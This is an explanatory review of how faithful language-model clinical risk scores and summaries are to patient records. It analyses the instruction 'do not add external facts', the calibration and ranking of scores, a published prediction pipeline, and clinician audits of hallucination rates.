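# Whether clinical risk scores written by language models can be trusted: unsupported risk factors and the instruction "do not add external facts"

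## What a language model's risk score contains and how it can go wrong

A clinical risk score is a number or category that shows how likely a patient is to have a given outcome in a given period, such as death during a hospital stay or a stroke within the next year. Doctors use these scores to decide who needs a drug, a scan or a bed in intensive care. Most scores come from either a short points system that a doctor can add up by hand or a statistical model trained on past patients' records. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now also take a patient's record and a written request and return a risk score, a list of the facts that raise or lower the risk, and a short justification.

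Those facts are the score's drivers. They account for much of its appeal, because a doctor can check a reason far more easily than a bare number. But a language model can also list a driver that appears nowhere in the record, and write it as fluently as the rest. A prompt can forbid this, and the one that Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) used in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* contains the line "Do not add external facts". Whether such an instruction can work depends partly on what counts as an external fact, which is less clear than it looks.

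### How a record becomes a prompt

Hospital databases hold much of a patient's history as codes, dates and measurements, which software has to write out as text before a language model can process them. Gao and colleagues turned each coded diagnosis and prescription into a snippet of the form "EVENT at AGE" and joined the snippets together. *REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of writing out intensive-care records: comma-separated rows, JSON (nested, labelled fields), LaTeX tables, template sentences and continuous prose. Large proprietary models tended to do better with comma-separated rows, open-source models with JSON, and small models with prose.

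Preparing a patient's data for a model can lose information. Wang and colleagues reduced each vital sign and laboratory result to its median over the first 24 hours, so a blood pressure that collapsed and recovered can look much like one that stayed stable. *Generative Foundation Model for Structured and Unstructured Electronic Health Records* (2025) warns that turning measurements into text can lose numerical precision and the order of events. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, marked a missing category with a question mark and a missing number with −1, so the model had to infer that a heart rate of −1 was not a real measurement. When checking a driver, "the record" therefore means the text the model received, which may contain less than the hospital's own records.

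The prompt then names the outcome and the period and specifies the form of the answer, usually a probability between 0 and 1, sometimes with a category, drivers and a justification. The model can write the probability as text, generating "0.4" the same way it generates any other word, or software can read the probabilities that the model assigns internally to each possible answer. Neither number starts as an estimate of how often similar patients have the outcome. For this reason, *RePrompT* (2026) replaces the written number with a separately trained output layer. *ViSTA* (2026) points out that in a model without further training, the internal probabilities have not been fitted to clinical outcomes.

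### What a calculator does differently

CHA₂DS₂-VASc is a widely used points system for stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for a previous stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief, stroke-like episode), one for diabetes, one for an age between 65 and 74, and points for the other factors on a short, fixed list. Patients with the same facts get the same total, and researchers have followed large groups of patients to measure how many at each total later had a stroke.

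A model trained on outcomes is harder to calculate by hand, but its inputs are just as fixed. Gao and colleagues built one by counting each patient's diagnoses and prescriptions in 388 categories, once for the past year and once for everything earlier. A learning algorithm then found which counts were associated with the outcome in patients whose outcome was known. A doctor can enter a wrong diagnosis into either tool, but neither tool can add a diagnosis that wasn't entered.

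A language model has no fixed list of inputs and, unless someone trains it further, has not been trained on the outcomes of the hospital's patients. It relies on stored knowledge, which it learned from its training text and can produce without the record. This knowledge is extensive. Wang and colleagues had models name the factors behind seven hospital outcomes without any patient data. Stored knowledge lets a model recognise that a line in the record matters for stroke, but it also lets the model produce factors typical of people at risk of stroke, whether or not this patient has them.

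### An invented patient

The following patient record and model answer are both invented. The patient is a 71-year-old man, and the model's task is to estimate his risk of stroke within a year.

> Atrial fibrillation at 69; metformin 500 MG oral tablet at 70; fracture of wrist at 71; atrial fibrillation at 71.

The model returns "Moderate" and a score of 0.40. It lists three drivers and adds one sentence of justification.

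| Statement in the output | In the record? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | Yes | Yes, if the record is right |
| Type 2 diabetes | Not stated; metformin suggests it | Probably |
| Previous transient ischaemic attack | No | Nobody can tell from the record |
| Atrial fibrillation lets clots form in the heart, and these can travel to the brain | No | Yes, as general medicine |

The entries in the two right-hand columns can differ because faithfulness is agreement with the supplied record, while truth is agreement with the world. The man may well have had a transient ischaemic attack that was treated at another hospital and never coded at this one. The driver would then be true but unfaithful, because the model had no grounds for it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found the same thing in one-sentence summaries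 of BBC news articles. One model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 although the article gave no year, which they called a factual hallucination.

"Hallucination" is the usual word in this literature for an unsupported statement, one that the record neither states nor entails, but not all researchers use it that way. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines a medical hallucination as misleading medical content, which is closer to a test of truth. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tests for faithfulness to the source. It found a hallucination rate of 40.6% in lay summaries of cancer research written by people, against 9.6% in scientific summaries written by language models. The two sets covered different articles,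 but a likely reason for the gap is that the human writers added background to help their readers, which a faithfulness test penalises when the source doesn't support it.

The diabetes driver is harder to judge. Doctors prescribe metformin mainly for type 2 diabetes, and most would infer diabetes from it without noticing. They also prescribe it to some people whose blood sugar is raised but below the diabetic range, so the record doesn't prove the diagnosis. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), from the company Augnito, sorts statements in clinical notes into tiers and counts direct statements, paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences as supported. This choice lowered the measured hallucination rate on one set of notes from 35% to 9%.

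These distinctions can change a patient's treatment. From the record alone, the man scores one point on CHA₂DS₂-VASc, for his age. Inferring the diabetes raises his score to two, at which guidelines usually recommend a blood thinner for a man. Adding the unsupported attack raises it to four.

### Two kinds of external fact

A source-only instruction, such as "do not add external facts", tells the model to use only the supplied text. In the invented output, "external fact" could mean a fact about the patient that is missing from the record, like the transient ischaemic attack, or a piece of medical knowledge, like the sentence about clots.

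When Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) labelled errors in summaries of hospital stays for *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, they treated the supplied text as the only ground truth about the patient but allowed general medical knowledge and advice that it didn't contain. The grading rules in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) are stricter and count a guideline that is absent from the input as a hallucination. The clot sentence would be acceptable under the first scheme but could well count as an error under the second.

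A model that strictly followed the instruction "do not add external facts" could copy out the man's record but couldn't produce a risk score from it. The record lists events and his age at each one, and nothing in it connects atrial fibrillation with stroke. A reader who knew no medicine would have no reason to choose atrial fibrillation over the entry about his wrist as a driver of the risk. Choosing a driver takes medical knowledge from outside the record, and so does deciding whether the risk is 2% or 40%.

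So the instruction makes sense only as a ban on new facts about the patient, perhaps with a request to leave general medicine out of the justification. Even this ban is ambiguous, because a model can combine medical knowledge with the record to infer a new fact about the patient. For example, if the record lists metformin, a model can infer that the patient has diabetes, because metformin treats diabetes. Unless the prompt addresses inference, it is unclear whether that fact counts as external.

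### Four questions about any such score

Evaluating a risk score involves four questions: whether the drivers are in the record, whether they are medically relevant, whether they produced the number, and whether the number is accurate and calibrated. A good answer to one does not settle the others.

Anyone with the patient's record can check whether it contains a driver the model cites, once they have a rule for which inferences count. In *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read the reasoning behind 60 false alarms, in which a model predicted a death or readmission that didn't happen. In 28.3% of them, at least one clinician found a factual inconsistency, such as an illness the patient didn't have. The clinicians found none in 15 correct predictions of a bad outcome. The samples are small, and they can't show whether an invented illness raised the score or only appeared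 in the explanation of a score that was already too high.

Assessing relevance takes clinical judgment. "Fracture of wrist" appears word for word in the invented record, so listing it would follow even the strictest source-only instruction, but it is almost useless to a doctor assessing stroke risk. Assessing relevance also means checking for important facts that the output leaves out. The model's list for the invented patient doesn't mention that he is 71. Apart from his diagnosis, his age is the only fact in the record as it stands for which the calculator gives a point.

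The hardest thing to tell from outside is whether the listed drivers produced the number. A points system adds up its drivers to get the total, but a language model only writes the list alongside the number, and if the prompt asks for the number first, the model writes it before the list exists. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT 18 facts about each of 435 intensive-care patients with brain haemorrhage, the same facts used by a model trained on outcomes. They also asked ChatGPT to rank the 18 by importance. Its rankings agreed only modestly with the weight each fact carried in the trained model (correlations of 0.32 to 0.47, where 1 is an identical order). The score for a patient's movement responses came near the bottom in the trained model and near the top in ChatGPT's rankings. ChatGPT's stated priorities therefore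 differed from what predicted death in this hospital group, but the comparison doesn't show whether its scores followed those priorities. Testing that requires changing a fact in the record and seeing whether the score changes.

The accuracy of the number has two parts, ranking and calibration. Ranking is measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is the agreement between stated risks and observed frequencies. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* gives the example that if a model is well calibrated, 30% of the patients it puts at 30% risk have the event. Halving every score doesn't change the AUROC but may ruin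 the calibration.

Language models have become competitive at ranking patients by risk, at least from free text. Zhu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, with no training for the task, reached an AUROC of 0.908 for predicting death from the first day's hospital notes, compared with 0.880 for the best older text model trained on outcomes. With coded and numerical records, the best fully trained model did better than GPT-5 at predicting hospital deaths, reaching 0.943 compared with 0.813.

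A risk score can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes an appendicitis system, part language model and part trained predictor, with a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.982 but a calibration slope of 0.513. The ideal slope is 1, and a value this low generally means that the high predicted risks are too high and the low ones too low. The diabetes model in *DIASENTINEL* (2026) predicted an average one-year risk of about 21% in a group where about 6% developed the disease. In both cases the developers could largely correct the probabilities afterwards because they had outcome data, which a doctor who pastes a record into a chatbot does not have.

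Kuo and colleagues ran no formal calibration test and caution against treating their results as one, but their figures allow a rough check. With their plainest prompt, ChatGPT gave a risk of 50% or more to about 96% of the patients who died and 44% of those who survived. That is over half of all the patients, so the average stated risk was at least 27%, while about 20% died. The invented patient's 0.40 would be a much larger overestimate, since the yearly stroke risk for a man like him is a few per cent.

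None of this is inherent to language models. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2026) describes Lang1, a language model trained further on hospital tasks with known outcomes. Its probabilities were well calibrated on all five tasks tested.

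## A published prompt that forbids external facts

Gao and colleagues printed all their prompts, so readers can see the line "Do not add external facts" in context. They wanted to know whether a pipeline of language models could predict outcomes from coded hospital records better than a model that counts diagnoses and prescriptions. They were not studying the effect of that line, so any evidence in their paper about source-only instructions is incidental.

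Gao and colleagues drew their patients from EHRSHOT, a research dataset that holds the coded histories of 6,739 Stanford Medicine patients but leaves out the doctors' notes (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, *EHRSHOT*, 2023). They used only diagnoses and prescriptions, so the model received no laboratory results. The median patient in their pancreatic cancer task had 43 diagnoses and 73 prescriptions on file, counting repeats.

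The pipeline predicted eight outcomes. Three concern the hospital stay: a stay of seven days or more, transfer to intensive care, and readmission within 30 days of discharge. The other five are first diagnoses, within a year, of pancreatic cancer, hypertension, heart attack, hyperlipidaemia (high blood fats) and lupus.

### What the prompt requires

The prompt assigns the model the role of a medical expert and provides the patient's current age and history, with the history written as a string of "EVENT at AGE" entries. It then requests a short summary of the patient's risk of one outcome. The wording is the same for all eight tasks except for the outcome and the period. The answer must be a JSON object with six fields.

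| Field | Required content | Can a program check it against the history? |
|---|---|---|
| risk_category | Low, Moderate or High | No |
| risk_score | A number from 0 to 1 | No |
| drivers_positive | Substrings of the history | Yes, for presence |
| drivers_negative | Substrings of the history | Yes, for presence |
| justification | Two to four sentences on the drivers and their timing | Only in part |
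| insufficient_evidence | True or false | No |

The prompt then gives five lines of guidance, the first of which bans external facts. The others tell the model to prefer conditions and drugs explicitly related to the outcome as positive drivers, give recent events more weight, prefer Low when the evidence is sparse or ambiguous, and keep the score within a fixed band for each category.

The substring rule constrains the drivers more than the ban on external facts does. A substring is a run of characters copied exactly from a longer text, so the rule excludes inferred facts from two of the six fields. If the history mentions metformin but doesn't contain the word "diabetes", metformin can be a driver but diabetes can't. The justification has no such rule, so it remains unclear whether the ban allows inference there.

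An earlier version of the pipeline was more explicit. *MoMA* (Gao, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) recommends telling the model that summarises clinical notes, "Do not guess or infer based on information that does not directly prove it." For laboratory results in the same pipeline, however, it recommends having the model consider indirect evidence, such as raised liver enzymes as a possible sign of heavy drinking.

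Some of the later prompt's requirements are hard to meet with its input. A list of diagnoses and prescriptions contains little that lowers anyone's risk, because a normal scan or a lifetime without smoking leads to neither a diagnosis nor a prescription. In the field for negative drivers, a model can write nothing, copy something irrelevant, or write "no history of smoking", which is neither supported by the input nor a substring of it.

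Timing raises a similar problem. The history gives ages in whole years, and in the one example that Gao and colleagues print, every visible event happened at 66. The entries are in time order, but they don't show whether an infection was last week or ten months ago. A model predicting readmission within 30 days still has to write a justification that mentions timing. "Cholangitis in the past month" would be unfaithful even though the diagnosis is in the record, because the record only supports "cholangitis at 66."

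The prompt's preference for Low puts patients with sparse histories in the same category, whether they are healthy or new to the hospital. The insufficient-evidence flag distinguishes the two only if somebody reads it. The flag also gives a model with little evidence an alternative to inventing a driver. This may well help, but the study did not test the same prompt without the flag.

### Why 0.5 does not mean 50%

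The guidance ties Low to scores from 0.10 to 0.33, Moderate to 0.34 to 0.66 and High to 0.67 to 0.90. A model that follows it can't assign any patient a risk below 10%. Yet in five of the eight tasks, fewer than 10% of the patients had the outcome. For lupus the figure was 2.6%, so even if every patient received the lowest permitted score, the average stated risk would be nearly four times the actual rate.

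The bands are also the same for every outcome. About a quarter of patients had a long stay, so a score of 0.34 for that outcome is a plausible estimate for someone whose risk is slightly above average. For pancreatic cancer, which 4.6% developed, the same score is more than seven times the average risk. A doctor might reasonably call a 10% risk of pancreatic cancer within a year high, but a model following the prompt would have to give a score of at least 0.67 to call it that.

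In the published example, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of two language models in the study, rated a 66-year-old patient with a blocked bile duct as Moderate, with a score of 0.5. That score is the exact midpoint of the Moderate band, so it adds little to the label. The patient later received a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer, but one outcome can't show whether half of the patients with this score would.

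Removing the bands would not by itself make the number a probability. The prompt contains no outcome rates or examples of past patients, so the model can set the scale only from its stored knowledge. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked two open models to state the risk of death for 3,228 intensive-care patients, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Seven values accounted for 75% of the answers from gpt-oss-120b and 87% of those from Qwen3-14B. Each model gave the same value to at least about a third of the patients, and the score cannot be used to rank patients who share a value.

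Newer and larger models estimate risk more accurately, but their estimates are still off. On a sepsis task in which 4% of cases were positive, Jang and colleagues found that the average gap between stated risk and observed frequency was 16 percentage points for GPT-5.1, 32 for gpt-oss-120b and 68 for the small Qwen3-4B.

Rescaling against known outcomes largely corrected the probabilities in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* and *DIASENTINEL*, but it can't separate patients who got the same score from the model.

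The prompt also puts the category and score before the drivers and justification, so the listed drivers can't have produced the 0.5. Qwen may still have detected the blocked bile duct while processing the history.

Putting the reasons first is not a simple fix. When Jang and colleagues had models reason before answering yes or no, the models' internal probabilities moved toward 0 or 1. For all 3,228 patients, gpt-oss-120b gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.9998. Many of the written rationales ended by stating the outcome, so the answer that followed mostly repeated it.

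### A second model makes the prediction

The pipeline's prediction comes from a separate text classifier, not from the score in the JSON object. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct or the smaller Llama-3-8B writes the summary, and the classifier, BGE-large or ClinicalBERT, turns it into a list of numbers. A final layer trained on known outcomes converts these numbers into a prediction. The AUROCs that Gao and colleagues report therefore measure how well the trained classifier predicts outcomes from the summary text. If 8% of the patients whom Qwen scores at 0.5 turn out to have the disease, the classifier can learn that rate.

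The paper may include a measurement of the language model on its own. A results column headed "Qwen only" lists an AUROC of 0.842 for pancreatic cancer and 0.688 for readmission. But the text never explains what the column measures, so these figures could be for the written score or for something else.

An invented driver can still help the trained classifier predict outcomes. Suppose Qwen writes "diabetes" whenever it sees metformin. The classifier learns how often those patients have the outcome, so the unsupported diagnosis becomes a useful signal. But a doctor reading the same summary would see a diagnosis that nobody made. *MoMA* explicitly leaves hallucination outside its main scope and relies on training against true outcomes to limit the damage. Its summaries are not meant for people to read. In the later paper, Gao and colleagues describe the summary as interpretable and print one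 for the reader to inspect, so its drivers need to be faithful to the patient's record.

The table gives the AUROC on each task for the best count-based model, the best version of the pipeline with the JSON prompt, and the same version with a free-text prompt. All figures use the earliest prediction for each patient.

| Outcome | Patients with the outcome | Counts | Pipeline, JSON prompt | Pipeline, free-text prompt |
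|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay | 24.9% | 0.816 | 0.811 | 0.737 |
| Intensive-care transfer | 4.5% | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.750 |
| Readmission | 8.2% | 0.741 | 0.776 | 0.609 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 4.6% | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.735 |
| Hypertension | 14.3% | 0.729 | 0.682 | 0.623 |
| Heart attack | 7.1% | 0.766 | 0.770 | 0.707 |
| Hyperlipidaemia | 12.7% | 0.732 | 0.713 | 0.665 |
| Lupus | 2.6% | 0.704 | 0.837 | 0.742 |

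The model that counts diagnoses and prescriptions outperformed the JSON pipeline in five of the eight comparisons, though by less than 0.001 on intensive-care transfer. The pipeline did better on readmission, heart attack and lupus. Its seemingly large lead on lupus comes from a test group with only 19 lupus patients, according to Wornow and colleagues. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.837 from so few cases is uncertain by about 0.11 in either direction. The count-based model did better on lupus when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which penalises false alarms more heavily when an outcome is rare.

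The pipeline's lead on readmission may be fragile for another reason. A shorter abstract by Gao and colleagues for the same workshop covers four outcomes, including readmission, but mentions only one comparison in which the pipeline did better, a precision-recall result for heart attack. The abstract seems to describe earlier experiments, so the lead on readmission probably appeared only after the models or set-up changed.

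None of these figures measures calibration, and the classifier's probabilities would also need checking. Wornow and colleagues report that 9.3% of patients in the training group for pancreatic cancer had the diagnosis, compared with 3.2% in the test group. A classifier that learned the training group's rate would tend to overstate the risk of patients in the test group, even if it ranked them well.

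### The comparison with free-text prompts

The last two columns of the table come closest in the paper to testing the prompt. The free-text prompts keep only the medical expert, the patient's age, the history and the request for a summary. The AUROC fell on all eight tasks, by 0.05 to 0.17, and fell most on readmission, from 0.776 to 0.609.

The free-text prompts lack "Do not add external facts", but they also lack the JSON fields, the copied drivers, the risk category, the number bands, the advice on recent events and the preference for Low. Any of these could have helped the classifier, so the difference can't be credited to that one instruction. Layout alone might account for a good part of it, because BGE-large accepts at most 512 tokens, or very roughly 400 words. The JSON object puts the category and the score at the start, while a long free-text summary could put its conclusion past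 that limit.

Testing the instruction "do not add external facts" would mean deleting only that line from the prompt. *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026) comes closer to this design. One of its prompts has the model remove the interpretive wording from a finished risk summary with as few other edits as possible, which separates the interpretation from the facts it rests on. Another has the model provide only factual evidence from the record, without weighing it or assessing risk.

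Even a well-controlled version of the experiment would need to count unsupported statements, because AUROC doesn't show whether the model added any. If deleting the instruction left the AUROC unchanged, the model might have added no external facts in either condition, or it might have added many that the classifier ignored.

It is also unclear which free-text prompts the researchers ran. The prompt printed as S11 has the heading for intensive-care transfer, but its instruction is to summarize the risk of lupus within a year. S12 has the heading for pancreatic cancer, but its instruction is to summarize the risk of intensive-care transfer. The readmission prompt matches its heading. If the experiment used the prompts as printed, the free-text results for intensive-care transfer and pancreatic cancer come partly from summaries about the wrong outcome. The mismatch may equally be a mistake in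 preparing the appendix, which still introduces its prompts as being for four tasks. The falls on the two tasks, 0.09 and 0.13, are in line with the others, so the results don't show which explanation is correct.

### What the study left uncounted

Gao and colleagues do not report how many drivers were missing from the patients' histories, with or without the instruction. They also do not report a count of unsupported statements in the justifications or a review of the summaries by clinicians. They do chart how often each summary mentions different kinds of disease.

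To make the chart, Gao and colleagues ran a program called MedCAT over the original histories and the summaries. It identified medical concepts and sorted them into the chapters of ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. They then compared each chapter's share of the mentions. In summaries written for pancreatic cancer, endocrine and metabolic diseases and mental and behavioural disorders each took up a larger share than in the histories. In summaries for intensive-care transfer, the share for diseases of the nervous system was larger. They reasonably take this as evidence that the summaries adapt to the task.

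The chart can't show whether the model selected facts or added them. Suppose a history has ten disease mentions, and two of them (20%) are endocrine. One summary keeps both endocrine mentions and two of the others, so the endocrine share rises to 50%. A second summary keeps one endocrine mention and two others, and adds a diabetes diagnosis that isn't in the history. Its endocrine share is also 50%, so the chart would show the same rise of 30 percentage points for both.

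Inferring diagnoses would have the same effect. For example, a thyroid drug in the original history doesn't belong to any disease chapter, but if the summary records it as a thyroid disorder, the endocrine share goes up.

Jang and colleagues counted severe hallucinations, such as a measurement that was not in the record, in a different system. They trained a small model to write one rationale for survival and one for death for each intensive-care patient. GPT-5.1 then checked 1,000 of the model's outputs and found severe hallucinations in 1.3%. In one published case, the model described the absence of elevated troponin, a marker of heart damage, as reassuring, but the patient's record contained no troponin result.

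They credit the low rate largely to an instruction in the prompt used to generate the training examples, which said to leave a rationale blank if nothing in the record supported it. That is plausible, but they didn't train a comparison model on examples generated without the instruction. GPT-5.1 also wrote the training examples for this dataset, so it was evaluating a model trained on its own output. The count also covers only severe cases. The rate can't be substituted for the one missing from Gao and colleagues' study, which used general models without this training and a very different kind of record.

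### Checking the drivers against the history

A program can make a first count of the drivers that break the substring rule by searching the history for each driver's exact text, ignoring capitalization. The search needs no second language model or clinician, and anyone with access to EHRSHOT could run it on new outputs from the published prompt.

The bile-duct case shows what such a check would find. The printed part of the patient's history includes "Obstruction of bile duct", "Cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder), "Cholangitis" (an infection of the bile ducts) and "Abdominal pain", along with painkillers and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine. Gao and colleagues write that Qwen cited biliary obstruction and cholangitis as positive drivers, but that wording may be their paraphrase. The strings in the table are illustrations, not the model's logged output.

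| Test string | Closest text in the printed history | Result | Is it supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholangitis | Cholangitis | Pass | Yes |
| biliary obstruction | Obstruction of bile duct | Fail | Yes, in other words |
| hypothyroidism | levothyroxine sodium 0.125 MG Oral Tablet | Fail | Only by inference |
| pancreatic mass | None | Fail | No |
| pain | Abdominal pain | Pass | Yes, but too vague to use |

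The program reports the same failure for all three strings, but each fails for a different reason. "Biliary obstruction" is the same condition as "Obstruction of bile duct", so the model would have broken the rule about copying without adding a fact. Hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid, is the usual reason for prescribing levothyroxine, but doctors also use the drug to suppress the regrowth of some thyroid cancers, so the prescription alone does not establish the diagnosis. The pancreatic mass is invented, and it is the most dangerous of the three because it would bear directly on the diagnosis in question.

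The rate of missing drivers would therefore depend heavily on the matching rule. If a summary listed cholangitis, biliary obstruction and hypothyroidism, the literal check would flag two of the three drivers as missing. A check with a dictionary of medical synonyms would flag one, and a check that also accepted reasonable inferences would flag none. A safer design might number the history entries and have the model return those numbers. This would remove the wording problem for the drivers, though not for the justification. Some working systems already use code to check a model's evidence.

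The check would pass "Pancreatic cancer" against an entry reading "Family history of pancreatic cancer", although this turns a relative's disease into the patient's. It also does not detect what the model left out. Jang and colleagues sampled ten answers from gpt-oss-120b about one intensive-care patient and printed two of them. One listed signs of deterioration, such as a falling platelet count, and predicted death. The other listed mostly signs of recovery, such as a reduced need for oxygen, and predicted survival. Both lists would pass if the model had copied every driver in them from the record.

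## Clinicians' audits of summaries against the record

A program can check whether the word "Cholangitis" appears in a history, but someone who knows medicine has to judge whether a paraphrase or an inferred diagnosis is fair to the record. Researchers have mostly asked clinicians to judge summaries, such as the letter a hospital sends to a patient's own doctor, and rarely risk scores. These audits are still relevant to drivers, because a model has to pick facts out of a record and restate them whether it is writing a summary or listing drivers.

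### Emergency visits in San Francisco

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo summarize doctors' notes from 100 adult visits to the emergency department at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The prompt included the instruction "Do not include any additional information not present in the note." Two trainee emergency doctors independently checked each summary against its note and settled disagreements by discussion, with a senior doctor's help if necessary.

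The reviewers looked for three kinds of error. An inaccuracy contradicts the note, an omission leaves out something relevant, and a hallucination adds invented information for which the note contains no correct value.

| Summaries with | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| At least one inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| At least one omission | 47% | 50% |
| No error of any kind | 33% | 10% |

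GPT-4 added information to about two summaries in five despite the instruction "do not add external facts". The instruction may still have helped, but the researchers didn't run the prompt without it.

The reviewers' comments describe 48 hallucinations in the GPT-4 summaries. In 15 of them, the model filled in words that the hospital had blanked out to protect patients' privacy. Another 27 were about what should happen after the visit, such as appointments, medication plans and advice on when to come back. The remaining six were other claims about the patient or the visit, with three about treatment in the department and one each about a symptom, a cause and a diagnosis.

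Those 15 are still worth counting. The blanks wouldn't exist in a working hospital, but real records have gaps too, and one of the blanks led to the most dangerous error in the study. GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, probably caused by a stroke, when the actual diagnosis was migraine.

A senior emergency doctor rated the potential harm of every GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57 for all errors and 0.42 for hallucinations, which rated lower than omissions or inaccuracies. The invented stroke was rated 6. These ratings are for errors in emergency visit summaries, and the same error could matter more in a risk score. One summary described a patient who had never smoked as a former smoker. Others left out one patient's estrogen use and another's known pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), both of which belong in any estimate of future clot risk.

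Much of the invented follow-up advice was medically appropriate. When Williams and colleagues excluded that advice and the filled-in blanks, the share of GPT-4 summaries with no errors rose from 33% to 47%. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so these rates are not estimates for the models of late 2026.

### Doctors add facts too

An earlier audit, by Hegselmann and colleagues, included summaries that doctors had written. Two final-year medical students marked every passage that was wrong or that the hospital-course section of the notes didn't support. They found 286 such passages in 100 summaries by doctors and 114 in 100 summaries by language models. Of the 286 passages in the doctors' summaries, 52 were unsupported medical conditions.

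Hegselmann and colleagues warn against treating the doctors' additions as mistakes, because a doctor may have taken a fact from another part of the notes or may know something about the patient that nobody wrote down. In their wider dataset, the hospital-course section averaged about 550 words, while all the notes before the discharge instructions averaged about 2,100.

A language model trained on doctors' summaries that contain unsupported facts can learn to add facts without having the doctors' knowledge. After training on 100 such summaries, Llama 2 produced an average of 2.60 unsupported or wrong passages per summary. Removing the unsupported material from the training examples lowered that average to 1.55 and reduced the number of unsupported conditions in 20 summaries from 16 to 7. GPT-4, given no examples, averaged 0.45 unsupported or wrong passages per summary and added one unsupported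 condition in 20 summaries.

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2025) offers a fairer human baseline. Reviewers compared summaries of 100 hospital stays at UCSF by doctors and GPT-4 Turbo, without being told who had written which. They found an average of 2.91 errors per summary for the model and 1.82 for the doctors. The preprint (Williams, Raghu Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) breaks these errors down by type and explains that the reviewers checked both summaries against all the earlier notes from the stay.

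| Errors per account | GPT-4 Turbo | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |

The difference in hallucinations could easily be due to chance. Doctors may also invent facts less often than the model does, because some of the hallucinations in their 0.31 figure may be true information that never reached the notes, and the model had only the notes. The model's clearest weakness was omitting information. Of the 11 errors across both sets of summaries that reviewers thought could cause permanent harm, ten were omissions and one was an inaccuracy.

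Hospitals usually intend a doctor to correct the model's draft. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) gave trainee doctors ten minutes with a patient's record and three minutes to edit an account of the stay written by either the model or the original doctor. Senior doctors then compared the two edited versions. They judged that the doctor's version had less confabulation (invented or erroneous entries) in 26% of 200 comparisons and the model's in 9.5%, and saw no difference in the rest. A short edit with access to the record therefore didn't remove every error from the model's drafts. The senior doctors attributed many of the errors to awkward wording and events in the wrong order, which would matter for any driver of a risk score that depends on timing.

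Some comparisons use ratings instead of error counts. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, doctors' notes received the top mark for correctness in 91% of ratings, and the model's notes did in 65%. These ratings don't show whether a lower mark reflects an invented fact or a misquoted one.

Clinicians who rate summaries without the full record can also miss invented facts. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, had eight clinicians rate 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital, with one summary in each pair written by a doctor and the other by GPT-4o. The clinicians reported no hallucinations, but they didn't have the full records, and the study didn't score hallucinations separately. If only one summary in a pair mentioned a plausible stroke, a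 rater might notice the difference but couldn't tell whether that summary had invented the stroke or the other had left it out. The lack of reported hallucinations therefore can't be compared with the 42% at UCSF.

### Errors per answer, per sentence and per patient

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest error rate in these audits. The researchers had 14 open models answer set questions about patients in breast cancer care, such as which breast had the tumour. They prompted the models to rely only on the record and allowed the answer "Unknown". An automatic grader marked 95.3% of the 1,664 answers from the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, as correct. An oncologist reviewed the 78 answers marked wrong and judged 48 of them, or 2.9% of the 1,664, to be clinically significant errors.

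The Finnish figure isn't directly comparable with UCSF's 42%, because it is a share of single answers, while the UCSF figure is a share of whole summaries. The Finnish set has about nine answers for each of its 183 patients. If the errors were independent, about 23% of patients would have at least one significant error. The paper doesn't report how many did. Each record had at most 21 questions, so the 48 errors could belong to anywhere from 3 to 48 patients, or 2% to 26% of them.

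The 2.9% also includes wrong answers of every kind, not just unsupported ones, and it may be too low. The main review didn't cover answers the grader had accepted. The same oncologist had written the reference answers twice, two months apart, and the researchers dropped the 242 of 1,927 questions on which the two versions disagreed. Those questions were probably among the harder ones.

The same arithmetic applies to rates per sentence. Asgari and colleagues report hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences. For a note of 30 sentences with independent errors, the chance of at least one is

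1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36.

So a rate of about one sentence in 70 would affect more than a third of such notes.

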